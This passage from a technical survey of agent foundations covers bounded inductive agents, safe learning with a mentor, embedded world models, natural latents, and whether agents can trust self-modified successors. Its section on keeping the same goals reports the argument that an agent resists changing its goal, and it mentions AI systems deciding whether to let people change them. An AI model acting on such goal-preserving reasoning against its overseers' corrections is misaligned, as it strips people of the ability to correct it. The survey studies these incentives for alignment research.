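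Garrabrant compares this with poker, where players give up some winnings to act the same way whatever cards they hold, so that their actions don't reveal their hands. Updateless decision theory would choose the policy using the agent's beliefs from before the coin toss, but a logical inductor has no suitable earlier beliefs to use.

### Promises that the agent can check

The trader in Garrabrant's example succeeds because nothing ever tests its claim about the ten. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid such claims by defining rewards only for the options the agent takes. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions, each with a finite list of options. In each round, it chooses an option, estimates that option's reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. A *hypothesis* is a program that recommends an option and *promises*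 a reward for it.

Let $e_t$ be the agent's estimate in round $t$, $r_t$ its reward and $h_t$ the hypothesis's promise. The agent *rejects* the hypothesis in any round where $h_t > e_t$. It can test the hypothesis only in rounds where it takes the recommended option. If $M$ is the set of test rounds, the hypothesis's *record* after $T$ rounds is

$$\sum_{t \in M,\; t \le T} (r_t - h_t)$$

A *bounded rational inductive agent* (BRIA) meets two conditions:

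- It does not overestimate. The average of $e_t - r_t$ over the first $T$ rounds has no positive limit, and eventually stays below any positive number.
- It covers every hypothesis in a chosen class. Either it rejects the hypothesis only finitely often, or the hypothesis's record in the rounds of rejection falls without limit.

In the five-and-ten problem, suppose the ten is worth 1 and the five 0.5. One hypothesis always recommends the ten and promises 1. Its record stays at 0 in every test, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimate must therefore be 1. Because the agent can't overestimate, its average reward must approach 1, so it takes the ten in almost every round. A hypothesis on which the ten is worthless can only recommend the five and promise 0.5, which doesn't stop the agent from testing the ten.

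### An auction between hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has some wealth and bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so one that has lost its money can eventually bid again.

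Suppose one hypothesis recommends the five and promises 0.9, which is too high, and another recommends the ten and promises 1. The first starts with wealth of 0.90 and the second with 0.35, and the allowance is 0.10 per round.

| Round | Bid for the five | Bid for the ten | Agent takes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.35 | Five | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.45 | Five | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.55 | Five | 0.5 |
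| 4 | 0.60 | 0.65 | Ten | 1 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 1.00 | Ten | 1 |

The first hypothesis loses 0.4 in round 1 because its promise was false. The second saves its allowance until it wins in round 4, and then has enough money to bid 1 in every later round. The first never bids more than 0.9, so it never wins again.

In the full construction, the allowance shrinks over time but adds up to infinity for each hypothesis. For example, hypothesis $i$ could receive $1/(n i^2)$ in round $n$. The agent's total overestimate can't exceed the total allowance, which in this example is about 24 after a million rounds, or an average of 0.000024 per round. A hypothesis that the agent keeps rejecting must have lost an unlimited amount of allowance, so its record falls without limit, as the second condition requires.

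This construction works for any class of hypotheses that a program can list, if each runs in time of order $g(t)$ in round $t$. The agent needs only slightly more time, $g(t)$ multiplied by a factor that can grow as slowly as we like. It generally can't run within the same limit as its hypotheses, because one of them could then compute the agent's choice, recommend a different action and promise a reward of 1. The agent would keep rejecting this hypothesis without ever testing it.

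### What the criterion guarantees

If one option always pays at least some amount that an efficient program can calculate, a BRIA's average reward will eventually be at least as high. The same is true of an option whose payoffs look random to the agent. Suppose that in round $t$ the agent can either take a fixed amount or make a bet that pays 1 if digit number $2^t$ of pi in binary is a 1. If the agent can't predict the digits better than chance, it learns to bet when the fixed amount is below 0.5 and to take the fixed amount when it is above. As with logical induction, this guarantee applies only to the long run, not to any single bet.

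A BRIA needn't have low regret. Suppose one option always pays 0.5, and a second option would pay 1 if the agent's program chooses the first and 0 if it chooses the second. Any deterministic agent has a regret of 0.5 per round, whichever option it takes. A BRIA learns to take the option that always pays 0.5.

Random choices would make low regret possible, but Oesterheld and colleagues argue that rationality shouldn't require low regret. In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that always takes the first option gets a reward of 0.75, when the second would have given it 1. An agent that always takes the second option gets only 0.25, a third as much, but has no regret because the first would also have given it 0.25.

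A BRIA takes one box in the original Newcomb's problem if the predictor is reliable. Its auction is deterministic, so a predictor that can run the agent's program also foresees its tests, which it couldn't do if they were random like the security guard's theft. A predictor no more powerful than the agent might not foresee the tests, and then the guarantee would not apply.

The promises are essential because an agent that simply followed whichever policy had earned more when tried might choose the worse one. Suppose it tries "take the largest number" only when the largest is 0.5, and tries "take the smallest number above 0.5" when the options are 0.6 and 0.9. The second policy is worse, but it looks better because it earned 0.6. With promises, the first policy can promise 0.9 in the second situation, and the agent has to find out whether it earns that much.

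### Two such agents in a game

When two BRIAs play a game repeatedly, each tries to maximize only its reward in the current round. In the long run, each gets at least its *maximin* value, the most it can guarantee with a fixed action. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that for any pattern of joint play that gives both players more than this, some pair of BRIAs settles arbitrarily close to it.

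Suppose that in a Prisoner's Dilemma each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and that if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The maximin value is 1, which is less than the reward for mutual cooperation, so two BRIAs can learn to cooperate almost always. In the proof, both usually cooperate and estimate a reward of 1.5. Occasionally, one of them tests a hypothesis that predicts a higher reward, and the other defects in that round. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and predicts 3 therefore gets only 1 when tested, so its record keeps falling.

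This shows that agents that meet the criterion can cooperate, but not that two independently designed agents would. The players in the proof coordinate their tests, and another pair of BRIAs could defect almost all the time. In matching pennies, no fixed action guarantees any reward, so the criterion doesn't rule out losing every round.

### Why some mistakes can't be part of learning

A BRIA has to test any hypothesis that keeps predicting more reward than the agent expects, including one that recommends driving off a cliff. If every option after the fall gives zero reward, the agent can still meet both conditions, because neither condition counts the rewards it would have received by staying on the road.

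*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a small example of why no learner can avoid all such traps. In one environment, a robot gets a reward of 1 per step as long as it presses button A, but if it ever presses B, it gets nothing from then on. In a second environment, the buttons are swapped. Before its first press, the robot has no evidence about which environment it is in. If it presses A with probability $p$, it falls into the trap with probability $1-p$ in the first environment and $p$ in the second. At least one of these probabilities is 1/2 or more, so in at least one of the environments the robot loses, on average, about half the available reward or more, however long it runs.

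Most theorems about regret assume that there are no traps, or that the environment resets after each episode. Others, like the theorem about Thompson sampling in games, compare the agent only with the best it could still do after a mistake. Kosoy notes that an algorithm with low regret in this weaker sense across a sufficiently general class of environments eventually enters every trap it encounters.

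### Asking an advisor

Kosoy's solution lets the agent delegate each round's action to an advisor instead of acting itself. When it delegates, it sees what the advisor did and what happened. The advisor must never take an action that lowers the best reward achievable in the long run, and in every state it must have at least some fixed chance of taking an optimal action. It needn't be good at the task, since an advisor that acts at random qualifies if the environment has no traps. An agent that always delegated could therefore do badly.

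The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor. It chooses its policy by Thompson sampling, acting on one randomly picked hypothesis at a time. It takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list, which makes the action safe because the advisor avoids traps. Otherwise, it delegates to the advisor. In the two-button example, the robot delegates once and sees the advisor press A. This rules out the second environment, so the robot can press A by itself from then on.

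The agent learns something from each delegation, because its hypotheses disagree about what the advisor might do. It has only a limited amount to learn, so it eventually stops needing help. If it plans about $H$ steps ahead, its total regret grows at most as $H^{3/4}$ and the number of delegations at most as $H^{1/4}$. For a horizon of 100 million steps, these factors are 1,000,000 and 100. Both bounds also grow with the number of hypotheses $N$, roughly as $N^{3/2}$.

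The agent isn't perfectly safe, because it drops hypotheses that become very unlikely and might drop the true one. It must also know its horizon in advance, and the theorem covers only finitely many states and actions. Delegation removes the danger of traps, but the agent still needs realizability, meaning that the true environment must be on its list of hypotheses.

Real agents rarely see the same state twice. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that, in general, a learner must either keep asking its mentor for help or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. It can avoid both outcomes if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that would be learnable if catastrophe were impossible.

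Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to agents that also have to earn rewards. They assume that what is right in one state is nearly right in similar states. Their agent asks for help when it intends an action that the mentor has never demonstrated in a similar enough state. Over $T$ steps, both the number of requests and the agent's regret relative to the mentor grow as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, apart from logarithmic factors, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. For a million steps, $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ is about 32,000 with one dimension and about 530,000 with ten.

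This agent aims only to match its mentor, whereas Kosoy's can learn to outperform its advisor. It must also measure perfectly how similar states are, and Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that recognising unfamiliar situations is still a major open problem. Their model doesn't cover learning caution without a mentor, as people do when they eat more carefully after food poisoning.

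## How can an agent find itself in its world model and keep its knowledge when its concepts change?

A robot that asks a mentor for help can avoid a cliff without knowing what the fall would do to it. To work that out for itself, it needs a model that includes the robot among the things that can fall. The laws of physics don't specify which object is the robot. Even with a description of every particle in a warehouse, the robot would still need to learn which particles it is made of and how their states produce its camera images.

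### A world with a slot for the agent

AIXI never has to find itself in its world model, because each of its hypotheses is a program that takes in AIXI's actions and returns its percepts. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* compares such an environment to an object with a slot that the agent fits into. Because the slot is always there, an AIXI-like agent can't properly represent its own destruction.

Suppose an AIXI-like robot considers driving under a hydraulic press. One of its hypotheses may predict black images and zero reward from then on. But the robot still plans what to do after each black image, because its hypotheses don't represent its procedure for choosing actions as something the press can destroy. As Wyeth and Hutter note, some of AIXI's hypotheses do allow the interaction to end. This is the closest AIXI comes to representing death, but such a hypothesis still doesn't describe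 a broken processor or a damaged robot that starts to choose badly.

*Naturalized induction* is the problem of learning world models that include the learner. In one approach MIRI outlines, the agent has knowledge of itself from introspection, hypotheses about the universe as seen from outside, and a *bridge hypothesis* that connects the two. For example, a robot's bridge hypothesis might be that a high voltage in a certain chip is what the robot reads as a red pixel. The robot could then predict that crushing the chip would end its readings. MIRI is not sure that this is the right structure and doubts that babies learn this way.

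Vanessa Kosoy argues in Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) that bridge hypotheses are also a problem for any learner that prefers simple explanations. The laws of physics may be short, Kosoy says, but the rules that turn quantum fields into camera images are extremely long. The complete hypothesis is therefore not simple, so it is unclear why a preference for simplicity should lead the agent to it.

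A learner that describes the world from its own viewpoint also takes some absurd hypotheses seriously. In Kosoy's example, someone blacks out an AI's camera with a towel, and the AI might consider the hypothesis that a constant of physics changes whenever all its pixels are black. If this condition takes ten bits to describe, the hypothesis starts with about 1/1,024 of the weight of ordinary physics, and no observation made before the towel counts against it. But a hypothesis that described the universe from outside would have to specify one camera among all the matter there is. If that took 10,000 bits, the hypothesis would start with only $2^{-10{,}000}$ of the weight of ordinary physics.

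### An agent made only of bits

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring removed the slot completely in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012). In their most extreme model, as Wyeth and Hutter describe it, the universe is a computation and the agent is a collection of bits in its memory. The rules of the universe can change or erase those bits like any others, so the model needs no special rule for the agent's destruction.

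The best agent is then the choice of bits with the highest expected score. With room for ten bits, a designer could find it by working out what would happen after each of the 1,024 possibilities and comparing their expected scores. This resembles bounded optimality, which also applies to whole programs instead of single actions. But bounded optimality assumes a machine that keeps running the program, whereas nothing in Orseau and Ring's universe has to run the ten bits as a program.

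Wyeth and Hutter accept that the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory of intelligence with so few assumptions is useful. The bits need not have inputs, memory or beliefs, so the model gives us little basis for proving how an agent learns. MIRI objects instead that the designer thinks about the universe from outside, while an embedded agent has to decide how to think from inside it.

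### Which computations does the universe run?

Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed *infra-Bayesian physicalism* in 2021. Its hypotheses describe the universe from outside, and the agent finds itself by looking for places where the universe runs the agent's source code. The agent can know its own code by the same method that lets a program print its own code.

Each hypothesis is a joint belief about physics and computation. Let $\Phi$ be the set of possible histories of the physical universe, and let $\Gamma$ be the set of possible assignments of outputs to all programs. The agent's beliefs about the two are connected. For example, when a computer is about to display the result of a long calculation, the agent may not know the result or what number will appear on the screen, but it knows that they will match.

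The agent can use these connections to tell which programs the universe runs. It considers what the physical world would be like if a program output 0 and if it output 1. It can do this without contradiction because infra-Bayesian beliefs are sets of distributions, so it can keep only the distributions that fit the output it is considering. If the two worlds would always differ, the universe is running the program, but if they would look the same, the agent has no reason to think so.

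There are also cases in between. Suppose a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the program outputs 0, and with probability 0.3 if it outputs 1. The two distributions share 0.3 of their probability on "on" and 0.1 on "off", an overlap of 0.4. The universe then runs the program with probability at least 0.6. Kosoy and Appel's *bridge transform* does this for all programs together. It turns a belief about $\Phi \times \Gamma$ into a belief about

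$$\Phi \times 2^{\Gamma} \times \Gamma$$

where an element of $2^{\Gamma}$ is a set of possible answers, and represents what the physical universe reveals about the outputs of programs.

This replaces a bridge hypothesis. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that the robot will see a red door, the robot considers its own program with a red door as the input. If the physical world would depend on whether that program outputs "left" or "right", the universe runs the program on a red door, which is what it means for the robot to see one. Once a press has crushed the robot, its program's outputs no longer affect the warehouse, so the hypothesis no longer implies that the robot sees anything.

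The number of copies of the agent doesn't matter in this theory. Kosoy defends this by asking when two copies become one. An AI running on two servers in separate rooms might seem to be two copies, but it is less clear whether an AI running on one server that calculates every byte twice to catch errors is one copy or two.

An agent that finds itself this way can't just trust its memory, because someone might be running its program with false memories. If it had to allow for this, it could never learn anything with certainty. Kosoy's agent therefore treats an output as its own choice only if the universe has also run it on every earlier part of the history it remembers, and if the remembered actions are ones it would have taken. It treats any other run of its program as an outside event. The 2021 article proves no bounds on the agent's losses, but Kosoy expects at least a simple one to hold.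 If the agent could find out which universe it is in through an experiment that causes no loss, it should do as well as if it had known from the start.

### The monotonicity principle

AIXI's rewards are part of its observations, but a physicalist agent can care about things it never observes, because its losses depend on which programs the universe runs and what they output. For example, it can want a distant person to have a good life, if a program can represent that life.

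But the agent's preferences must obey the *monotonicity principle*, by which running more programs can never make things worse, so the agent can't want a program not to run. Kosoy calls this the weirdest and most controversial part of the theory, and Filan found it counterintuitive. A person who cares about others wants happy lives to exist, which the principle allows, but also wants lives of pure suffering not to exist, which it rules out.

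The principle follows from how the agent handles uncertainty. The agent can be certain that a program is running, but never that it isn't, because any description of the universe might leave out finer detail. For all the agent knows, some smaller structure beneath the quantum fields could be running the program.

Suppose the agent can switch off a server that runs a program in which someone suffers, and its loss is 1 if the program runs and 0 if it doesn't. Leaving the server on gives a loss of 1. Switching it off has a worst-case loss of 1 too, because the program might still be running somewhere else, so the agent has no reason to switch it off. Now suppose the person in the program has a happy life, and the loss is 0 if the program runs and 1 if it doesn't. The agent leaves the server on, because that guarantees a loss of 0, while switching it off has a worst-case loss of 1.

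Kosoy only speculated about how to interpret the principle. The agent can still prefer some outputs of a program to others, which makes the restriction less severe but doesn't remove it. For example, the agent could want the program that represents a society to run in a way that treats people well.

Another consequence is that the agent values a simulation of a thing as much as the thing itself. Kosoy considers this open to objection but also liberating, because the agent's goals don't depend on what the universe is made of. If it learned that the basic components were strings instead of quarks, it would still want the same programs to run.

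### When a concept disappears

Few agents have goals stated only in terms of programs. If an agent adopts a better model of the world that lacks the objects its goals refer to, it faces an *ontological crisis*, which Peter de Blanc described in 2011. Suppose a robot runs a cold store and believes the old theory that heat is a fluid called caloric. Its goal is to keep caloric out of the room. Then it learns that heat is the motion of molecules and that caloric doesn't exist.

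The robot's goal no longer refers to anything, and much of what it knows is also stated in terms of the fluid. But it should not forget that fish spoils in a warm room. MIRI points out that people's values survive changes in physical theory because the things they value, like tables and chairs, belong to high-level models that such changes do not affect. It is harder to say what should happen to values when the high-level model itself changes radically.

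### Natural latents

A *latent variable* is an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain observations. Two models can make exactly the same predictions with very different latent variables. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when a latent variable in one model must be a function of the latent variables in the other.

They consider two Bayesian learners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each learner's latent variable must explain everything that connects the two observations. Alice's latent variable $\Lambda$ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

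- *Mediation*: once we know $\Lambda$, learning $X_1$ tells us nothing more about $X_2$.
- *Redundancy*: we can work out $\Lambda$ from $X_1$ alone, and also from $X_2$ alone.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whichever latent variable Bob uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

Suppose every delivery to the cold store has two crates, and either both contain fish or both contain vegetables. Each crate has a label with a letter for its contents and a random digit, such as F7 and F3. The letter is a natural latent. We can read it from either label, and once we know it, we learn nothing more about one label by reading the other. Bob might instead use the whole first label, F7, to explain why the crates match. His explanation also works, and the label determines Alice's letter.

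The same example shows why redundancy is necessary. If Alice used the whole first label as her latent variable, Bob could use the whole second one. Each would explain the connection between the crates, but Bob's F3 wouldn't determine Alice's 7. Since Bob can always use either observation as his latent variable, each observation alone must determine Alice's.

The theorem still holds approximately when the conditions do. If $\Lambda$ meets the mediation condition to within $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ bits, and another variable $\Lambda'$ meets the redundancy condition to within $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits, then

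$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

where the left side is the uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ that remains once we know $\Lambda$. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and then another 1,000 times. The bias explains everything the two batches have in common, so $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ is zero. Let $\Lambda'$ be whether most of the first batch landed heads. The second batch nearly always reveals this, except when the coin is close to fair, and the average uncertainty is 0.058 bits. Knowing the bias therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side won the first batch.

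Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. Suppose two sensors each identify the contents of a crate correctly 80% of the time. Their readings are related, but we can't infer anything about one with certainty from the other. With 500 readings from each sensor, we can almost certainly identify the contents from either set alone, so the contents become an approximate natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations in this way.

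The main physical example is temperature. In a container of gas that has settled down, we can estimate the temperature accurately from any moderately large portion. Given the temperature, the detailed motions in two well-separated portions are almost independent. Any later theory that makes the same predictions about the two portions, and explains what they have in common, must therefore determine the temperature. So if the robot in the cold store recorded that fish spoils above a certain temperature, that knowledge carries over to the theory of molecules. The theorem does not guarantee that the idea that a fluid causes the temperature will also carry over.

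The theorem guarantees only that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents still have to find out which words refer to which natural latents. The theorem also doesn't limit how long the translation takes to compute. If Bob stored the letters in an unbreakable code, the letters would still be a function of what he stored, but a bounded agent could never recover them.

### Condensation

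Alice's letter is a single concept, while a world model needs many concepts of different scope. Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) deals with whole systems of latent variables. Demski's review *Condensation* (2025) explains the theory with an information desk whose clerks keep their knowledge in notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The clerks want to fetch as little text as possible, no matter how much they store.

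*Elementary Condensation* (2026) gives a small example. A fair coin flip determines whether three words are about animals or tools. Each word is then equally likely to be either of two words on that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". The topic takes one bit, and each word takes one more. The table shows how many bits a clerk has to fetch to answer questions about the words.

| Notebooks | Word 1 | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three |
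|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one notebook | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| One full notebook per word | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Shared topic notebook for words 2 and 3 only | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Shared topic notebook for all three words | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Smallest possible | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

A single compressed file is the best way to store everything, but the clerk has to fetch all of it to answer any question. Separate notebooks each repeat the topic. A topic notebook with tags for all three words is the only option that gives the smallest possible number in every column.

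In general, a notebook can rely on others that have all its tags and more, since the clerk will fetch those too. The cost of a notebook is therefore only the information it adds to them. Let $\Lambda_S$ be the contents of the notebook with the set of tags $S$, and let $\Lambda_{\supsetneq S}$ be the contents of those with all these tags and more. For a set of questions $A$ with answers $X_A$, the total cost satisfies

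$$\sum_{S \cap A \neq \varnothing} H\big(\Lambda_S \mid \Lambda_{\supsetneq S}\big) \;\ge\; H(X_A)$$

If the two sides are equal for every set of questions, the notebooks are a *perfect condensation*. Eisenstat proves that in any two perfect condensations of the same variables, the notebooks with at least a given set of tags contain the same information, though it may be divided differently among them. In the example, anyone who organises the three words perfectly must put the topic in a notebook with all three tags. A natural latent is a simple case of this, with one shared notebook and a separate one for each observation.

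Perfect condensation is often impossible, so approximate versions matter. Eisenstat's *Research directions in condensation* (2026) considers a set of biased dice, where each observation is the sum of two rolls from different dice. If there are enough observations, and no two dice contribute to nearly the same ones, two good systems of latent variables should match one to one, with one variable for each die's bias. If some dice do contribute to nearly the same observations, each variable in one system still follows from a small number of variables in the other.

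Eisenstat would like less artificial examples. In a picture of a tree, the position of a branch is part of the evidence for the position of the tree, so the two concepts are hard to separate. A similar difficulty arises with a random walk, in which each step goes up or down at random. If two people summarise the same walk but record its position at different times, their records correspond only roughly.

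*Elementary Condensation* also applied the retrieval score to concepts extracted from small language models. One extraction method scored better when the shared concepts were rare yes-or-no features, and another scored better when the shared concept was which of 50 words had come first. The experiment did not test the theory's central claim that two good systems contain the same concepts.

Demski has two main criticisms. The theory counts the text a clerk fetches but not the work of reasoning from it, so it leaves out the limits of a bounded agent. The rule that the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag also seems artificial. If the clerk could choose more freely, the system that fetches the least text would store a separate short answer for every question, with no shared concepts. Counting stored text as well might bring shared concepts back, but this would be a different theory.

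### A concept of oneself

Both theories take some variables as given. Demski's *Condensation and Relevance* (2026) explains that the theorems can show that the two agents share more abstract concepts only if the agents already agree that these variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments, exist. Wentworth and Lorell also require the agents to make the same predictions about the variables.

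A learner that models itself can break this requirement when a new theory changes what it would do. Suppose the robot in the cold store would open the left vent under its old theory of heat and the right vent under its new one. Even if the theories agree exactly about what each vent does, the robot uses the old one to predict the temperatures after opening the left vent, and the new one to predict the temperatures after opening the right. These predictions differ, so the theorem doesn't apply. We could compare the theories' predictions for each vent separately, but then the robot's action is an outside input again, and the model has a slot for the agent.

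The robot's concept of itself raises a further difficulty. If the robot runs one of two versions of its software, a long enough record of its turns on either Monday or Tuesday reveals which one. If the two records are also independent given the version, then the version is an approximate natural latent, and any observer who explains what the two days have in common must have a concept that determines the version. But if the robot rewrites its software on Monday night, the two records may no longer have a version in common. Neither theory has a result that the robot could use to decide which of its concepts of itself should survive the rewrite.

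## When can an agent trust its later self?

A robot that rewrites its software on Monday night will depend on conclusions that the new version reaches on Tuesday. If it could work them out in advance, it would hardly need the new version. Any bounded agent has the same problem whenever it plans to think later. If a robot starts a week-long calculation and intends to act on the result, it has to expect, before it sees the result, that acting on it will be a good idea. Otherwise it does better to commit to an action now, and then nothing it learns during the week can affect what it does.

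Demski and colleagues say that an agent at one moment *trusts* an agent at another moment if it would not choose to modify the other, given the chance. A set of properties *tiles* if agents with those properties trust their later selves, so the properties repeat over time like tiles across a floor. Whether an agent trusts its later self can depend on which modifications are available. The two agents can also be different individuals, such as a person deciding whether to rely on an AI system, or an AI system deciding whether to let people change it.

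### Keeping the same goals

A robot whose goal is to deliver parcels has a reason to keep that goal. If it changed its goal to counting pallets, it would deliver fewer parcels, which is bad according to its current goal. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) traces this argument to Jürgen Schmidhuber and Stephen Omohundro, and lists three assumptions the argument needs. The agent must judge future events by its current goal, that goal must not favour a change of goal, and the agent must be able to predict how a modification would affect its later behaviour.

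*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) shows that designers of such an agent don't have to penalise self-modification. This helps because some modifications are good, such as one that makes the same decisions faster, and it would be hard to write a penalty that exempted only those. The proof assumes that the agent's observations do not depend on how it has modified itself, which requires some protection for its internal parts.

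The assumption about prediction is the difficult one for a bounded agent. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) models a self-modifying agent as choosing both an action and the policy that will choose its next action at every step. The next policy then chooses its own successor, so mistakes can accumulate. If each rewrite has a 99% chance of preserving the robot's goal, the goal has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 rewrites. The robot can't avoid this by checking everything each successor would do, because a successor worth having can do things the robot can't predict.

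In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff required any theory of self-trust to satisfy the *Vingean principle*, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Under this principle, an agent must be able to trust a successor without predicting its exact choices. Similarly, we can expect a strong chess program to beat us without predicting its moves. The agent has to reason about general properties of the successor, such as its goal and how it makes decisions.

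### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose the warehouse robot acts only when it has proved that an action is safe, meaning that no shelf will fall. It wants to hand control to a faster version of itself with the same axioms and the same rule. It can easily prove that the new version will take an action $b$ only after proving that $b$ is safe. To approve the new version in advance, it also needs to prove, for every action $b$, that

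$$\Box\,\text{Safe}(b) \to \text{Safe}(b)$$

In words, if the shared axioms prove that $b$ is safe, then $b$ is safe. By Löb's theorem, the robot can prove this only for actions it can already prove safe. If it could prove this for an action that would bring down a shelf, it could also prove that the action is safe, even though it isn't. A robot with reliable axioms therefore can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. *Tiling Agents*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, calls this the *Löbian obstacle*.

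The robot could approve a successor with weaker axioms. Let system 0 be Peano arithmetic, and let each later system add the axiom that everything the previous one proves is true. A robot that uses system 3 can approve a successor that uses system 2, and so on down to system 0. After three rewrites, the robot has only Peano arithmetic left and can't approve another successor in this way. Each generation can also prove less than the one before, although a robot would usually rewrite itself to become more capable.

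*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests another workaround, which is to use the new version only as an assistant that proves theorems and not let it act. The original robot then only has to accept particular judgements, such as that a certain action is permitted, rather than approve all of the assistant's future judgements at once. But the original has to stay in charge, so it can't replace itself. The problem is much harder if the new version may act.

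Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for reasoning with probabilities. This doesn't let a reasoner be sure that its own beliefs are coherent, but to leave itself unchanged, an agent may only need to expect that rewriting itself would bring no more reward. In a comment on *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski describes losing interest in the proof-based approach, partly because expected reward better describes how agents choose, and partly because proving that a whole system is safe seems better than requiring a safety proof for every action.

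### Why updating gives an agent a reason to rewrite itself

Expected reward brings a problem of its own, which counterfactual mugging illustrates. In the version that Demski and colleagues use, a perfect predictor asks the agent for $10 if a fair coin lands heads, and on tails gives it $100 if it would have paid. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

$$0.5 \times \$100 - 0.5 \times \$10 = \$45$$

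An agent that updates on the toss refuses to pay after heads. Before the toss, it can foresee this and would give an engineer up to $45 to rewire it to pay. Its way of making decisions therefore doesn't tile. Causal decision theory gives an agent a similar reason to rewrite itself before it faces Newcomb's problem.

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009 to remove such incentives. Dai's original version, now called UDT 1.0, chooses one action at a time. After observation $o$, it takes the action

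$$\pi^*(o) = \arg\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_p\big(u \mid \pi^*(o) = a\big)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the agent's policy, $u$ is its reward, and $p$ is its prior, which it never updates. After seeing heads, the agent pays because, under its prior, "I pay when I see heads" is worth $45 and "I refuse when I see heads" is worth nothing.

An agent using UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an experimenter asks the agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other press will be green with probability $g$, pressing green has an expected payoff of $10g$ dollars and pressing red has an expected payoff of $5(1-g)$ dollars. It presses red whenever $g$ is below 1/3. If it does this both times, it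 gets $5 when it could have had $10.

UDT 1.1, which Dai introduced in 2010, chooses the whole policy at once:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_p\big(u \mid \pi^* = \pi\big)$$

It compares the four possible pairs of presses and presses green both times. But the number of policies grows very quickly. An agent with two options after each of 20 possible observations has about a million policies to compare, whereas UDT 1.0 compares only two actions at a time.

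### Two theorems that assume too much

Demski and colleagues published what they believe are the first tiling theorems for UDT. They treat a self-modification as an action that forces the agent to respond in a certain way to some later observation. For example, a robot might use a soldering iron on itself in the morning so that it must turn right at a junction in the afternoon. Each such action has a harmless imitation that looks the same to anyone watching, such as pretending to solder. Any policy that includes self-modification therefore has an *effective policy*, which produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification. In the example, the robot pretends to solder in the morning and then chooses to turn right.

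If a world rewards agents for rewriting themselves, no theorem can show that they won't. Demski and colleagues therefore assume that the world is *fair*, meaning that rewards depend only on what agents do, not on how they think. A fair world may punish an agent for walking east, because the agent can walk in another direction, but not for being written in C++ instead of Python. Under their first version of this assumption, Policy Fairness, two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected reward.

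The first theorem is that, under Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that includes self-modification. This follows directly because every such policy has an effective policy that is just as good and involves no self-modification.

Demski and colleagues consider this result unsatisfying. A single calculation settles every action in advance, so the agent never has to trust a decision that it hasn't made yet. The result therefore doesn't cover agents that have to think further when they reach a new situation.

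UDT 1.0 leaves its later choices open, but an agent that fears it will press red has good reason to modify itself. The second theorem excludes this case with an assumption called Policy Coordination. This assumption says that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, then each of that policy's actions, considered alone, must also look at least as good as the agent's actual choice. The button-presser violates this assumption because pressing green both times is better overall, but each green press looks worse when considered alone.

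Under both assumptions, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself. Suppose the robot strictly preferred soldering in the morning. Policy Fairness implies that its effective policy is just as good overall as its actual one. Policy Coordination then implies that the effective policy's morning action, only pretending to solder, must look at least as good as soldering, which contradicts the strict preference.

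Here the agent trusts itself only because the theorem assumes that it thinks well of its own decisions. Demski and colleagues call this assumption bold and unjustifiable, and say it doesn't explain how features of a decision procedure could make the procedure trustworthy.

### An agent that reasons about its own rule

The third theorem requires the agent to reason about how it will decide. It allows only self-modifications that change the agent's response to a single other observation and don't force any further self-modification. The proof compares soldering in the morning with the robot's ordinary options.

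1. A finer version of the fairness assumption makes soldering worth exactly as much as pretending to solder, given that the robot turns right in the afternoon.
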